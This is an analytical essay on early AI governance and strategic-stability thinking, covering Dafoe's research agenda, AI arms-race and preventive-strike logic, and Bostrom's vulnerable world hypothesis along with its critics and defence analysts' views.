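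Allan Dafoe's agenda was the main attempt to tell researchers what to work on. He directed the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, which had almost a dozen members when he described it in 80,000 Hours' *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*. In *GovAI Annual Report 2018* he called the field "in its infancy". He wrote in the agenda's abstract that experts expect AI to reach superhuman capabilities in strategic domains in the coming decades, and he listed shifts in national power, strategic instability and a race that sacrifices safety among the risks.

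In a talk at Stanford, announced in CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution*, Dafoe divided the subject into the technical landscape, AI politics and AI governance. Under politics he asked what problems of conflict and cooperation the main actors would face, and how they could overcome "dangerous conflictual dynamics, in particular an international arms race". His earlier work on the causes of war had examined reputation and honour, which the race models leave out. A government that cared about its reputation or honour might refuse to back down when a rival threatened its project, even if backing down would be safer.

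Dafoe also considered how states might avoid a race by having outside bodies set standards, verify compliance and enforce the rules. He thought an international safety agency was almost certainly feasible and worth pursuing. He was hopeful partly because relations between China and the West were fairly cooperative compared with those in other arms races. Washington's later restrictions on chip sales to China weakened that reason.

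People in the field were by then learning the theory they would need to study a preventive attack. Zwetsloot (2018) compiled a reading list on AI and international security for a July 2018 training course, with headings for bargaining, verification and enforcement, signalling, and deterrence and assurance. Patell and Guest's later work on reassuring rivals uses several of these ideas. Workshops still drew heavily on the same few institutes. The participants listed in Foresight Institute's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), a report on coordination between great powers, include Armstrong, two people from MIRI, one from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and a researcher from Google Brain.

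Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy's *Beyond MAD?* (2018), whose title alludes to mutual assured destruction, drew on the history of other transformative technologies to consider a possible AGI arms race. It proposed ways to manage AGI development without endangering global stability.

### The vulnerable world and the safe first strike

In 2019 Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put a ball back. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

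Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no global institution can reliably solve problems that involve vital national interests, and people and governments have very varied motives. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

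Bostrom begins with a thought experiment called "easy nukes". He imagines that after the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, a bomb had turned out to need only a battery, some glass and a piece of metal. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, and a small fraction of people would have used such bombs to destroy cities. In reality a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, and Bostrom attributes this to luck.

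In a companion case, "safe first strike", only advanced states can build nuclear weapons, but each has a strong incentive to use them first. Many strategists believe that the Cold War became more stable by the mid-1960s, when both superpowers had forces that could survive an attack and retaliate. Before then, American war plans leaned much more towards a preemptive strike in a crisis. Submarines did the most to make retaliation possible, because an attacker could not expect to find them all. Bombers kept in the air around the clock were expensive and risked accidents, and a force of silo-based missiles large enough to survive an attack might also be large enough to disarm the other side.

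Bostrom then imagines a world in which submarines are easy to track, a nuclear explosion destroys other nuclear weapons over a much wider area than in reality, and launches are so hard to detect that nobody can fire back in time. Neither side could protect its forces, so whichever struck first would survive fairly intact, or might think it would, and the other would be destroyed. Mutual fear could easily start an all-out war.

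A simple calculation, which is not Bostrom's, shows how much such changes matter. Suppose a government loses *a* if its enemy strikes first, *b* if it strikes first itself, and nothing if nobody strikes. If it thinks the enemy will strike with probability *p*, waiting costs it *pa* on average, so it does better to strike when

*p* > *b* ÷ *a*

If retaliation would do 80 per cent as much damage as an enemy first strike, the government should attack only when it is more than 80 per cent sure that the enemy is about to. If new technology cuts the damage from retaliation to 5 per cent of that from a first strike, the government need only be just over 5 per cent sure. Each side also has to allow for the other making the same calculation.

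Bostrom calls the general case a Type-2a vulnerability, in which some level of technology gives powerful actors both the ability and the incentive to devastate civilisation. He doesn't say how strong the incentive must be. The United States had some incentive to attack the Soviet Union during the American nuclear monopoly and never did, so a technology that fits his description need not lead to war. *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reworks his scheme in terms of expected harm, which combines likelihood with severity. On that measure, a weapon that raised the yearly risk of nuclear war from 1 to 3 per cent would be a serious danger, even though war would remain unlikely in any one year.

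A safe first strike would be preemptive, because both sides already have the weapons and each fears that the other is about to use them. An attack on an unfinished AGI project is a different case, but a government that expects AGI to make a disarming strike safe has a reason to attack before its rival's project gets that far. Delaney thinks that even a superintelligence would find it very difficult to neutralise nuclear weapons before rivals noticed and intervened. If he is right, the most dangerous period would be when the leader could not yet strike safely and its rivals could still do it great harm.

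### How far the hypothesis concerns AI

AI is a minor topic in the paper. Bostrom lists it with biological weapons, atomically precise manufacturing and swarms of killer drones as something that might one day make a first strike attractive. In an endnote he adds that advances in remote sensing, data processing, AI and drones already threaten nuclear deterrence, especially for states with small arsenals. He also imagines AI as a surveillance tool and, in another note, as a police force that could help a ruler kill much of his own population.

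Bostrom discusses a race to superintelligence only in an endnote to a thought experiment based on the Manhattan Project scientists' fear of igniting the atmosphere. He supposes that their calculations had left a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that settling the question would have taken ten more years of study. They would have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. In the endnote, he says that a leading AI developer could face a similar choice between launching its AI before it is safe and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

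The danger he describes in that note is haste, as in the 2013 race model he cites. The 2019 paper does not mention the desperate strike described in *Superintelligence*, although such a strike would fit his category well.

### Remedies for a first-strike technology

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restricting technology, changing people's motives, extremely effective policing, and effective global governance. He thinks stopping all invention is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. He would rather slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. To prevent a first strike, this might mean learning to hide submarines before anyone learns to find them. Such a policy delays the danger, but it cannot remove it if attack keeps its advantage permanently.

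Changing motives is more promising for first strikes than for easy nukes, because only a few governments have to change. A safe first strike would be much less alarming if the states concerned regarded each other as Finland and Sweden do. Policing is less useful against first strikes. Bostrom offers the "High-tech Panopticon" as an answer to easy nukes. In it, everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI checks the recordings for signs that somebody is preparing an act of mass destruction. He says that better surveillance at home might make arms treaties easier to verify, but might just as plausibly make conflict between states worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments' power to tax, conscript and spread propaganda.

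Bostrom writes that with effective global governance the solution "becomes trivial", because a world authority could forbid the strike. It could have all nuclear weapons dismantled and send in inspectors, or keep its own arsenal in case somebody cheated. The Baruch Plan failed over terms much like these. Bostrom adds that, for the purposes of his hypothesis, one superpower could also be enough if it became dominant enough to impose safety on everybody else in an emergency. He does not claim that this would be desirable overall.

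This last remedy could itself provoke a preventive war, because rivals might attack Bostrom's superpower before it gained control, even if it could prevent first strikes afterward.

Bostrom also doubts that governments can wait until a danger becomes obvious. During the Cold War both superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real threat, yet several decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. Negotiators need time to explain why an agreement is necessary, answer objections and settle the details, and one reluctant country can hold up the rest. There might be little or no time between a clear warning and the moment when protection has to be in place. This is an argument against any plan to negotiate over AGI only after an intelligence explosion has visibly begun.

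### Objections to the hypothesis

The most obvious objection is that stronger global governance might do more harm than the dangers it is meant to prevent. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could help despots survive, and that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, no other country might be left to show a better way. He leaves it to others to weigh these harms, so his argument gives one reason for stronger global governance but is far from a complete case.

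Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warned against relying too much on governance. The history of nuclear weapons partly supports him, because a first strike became less attractive as the superpowers improved their submarines and missiles. But this trend may not continue. A former American naval commander whom Bostrom quotes said that for a time the US Navy knew exactly where the Soviet missile submarines were.

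Michael Nielsen takes the hypothesis more seriously. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), he contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", the idea that technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if governance stays as it is. He sees a range of positions between the two and thinks much of the disagreement about existential risk comes from where people fall in that range. He also thinks it is a mistake to approach Bostrom's paper mainly through worries about superintelligence.

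Nielsen points out that simple recipes for catastrophe depend on more than the laws of physics. Whether a virus causes a pandemic depends partly on people's existing immunity. The same is true of first strikes, because a state can often make one unsafe for the attacker by building more submarines or dispersing its missiles. This requires neither a world government nor an attack on anyone. Bostrom's thought experiment rules this out by assuming that no force can survive a first strike, which may be true of some future technology but has not been true so far.

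Belief in the vulnerable world hypothesis can also make force look reasonable. The EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis* cites Russell's 1945 speech in the House of Lords, given after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, as an early version of the idea. Three years later, he recommended that the West threaten the Soviet Union with war.

### What defence analysts said

Defence analysts in the same years wrote mostly about AI systems that existed or soon would. An article in Foreign Affairs (2019) said there was "no need to fear a robot uprising". It mainly warned that the perception of a race would prompt every country to deploy unsafe AI, endangering itself as much as its opponents. This resembles the logic of the 2013 model, but the article is about ordinary military and commercial software.

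Defense One (2018) published an argument that the strategic importance of AI goes well beyond weapons, since automation could eliminate jobs and widen inequality within and between nations. According to an article in Foreign Policy (2018), the private sector was now leading AI development, and many countries, from Canada to Singapore, could make major progress. Many governments would probably have incentives to act alone, according to the same article. If progress were that widespread, an attack on any one project would achieve little.

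The military journal article *Artificial Intelligence & Future Warfare* is the most explicit about AI's limits. It concludes that AI alone had "few genuinely strategic effects" at the time and mainly strengthened other capabilities, such as cyberweapons, robotics and guided missiles. A government that held this view would have no reason to bomb a rival's AI laboratory, though it might worry about the rival's AI-assisted missiles.

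RAND's 2018 study *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn, warned that AI could undermine nuclear stability by 2040 even with modest technical progress. This scenario resembles Bostrom's safe first strike but doesn't require superintelligence, so a state could come to fear a disarming strike made possible by AI that falls short of AGI.

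Official interest in AGI itself came later. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In the 2025 collection from Perry World House and RAND, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make the world more stable by shortening the ambiguous period before AGI arrives. A frightened rival would have less time to make a mistake, but developers would also have less time for safety work like the six months in Bostrom's example.
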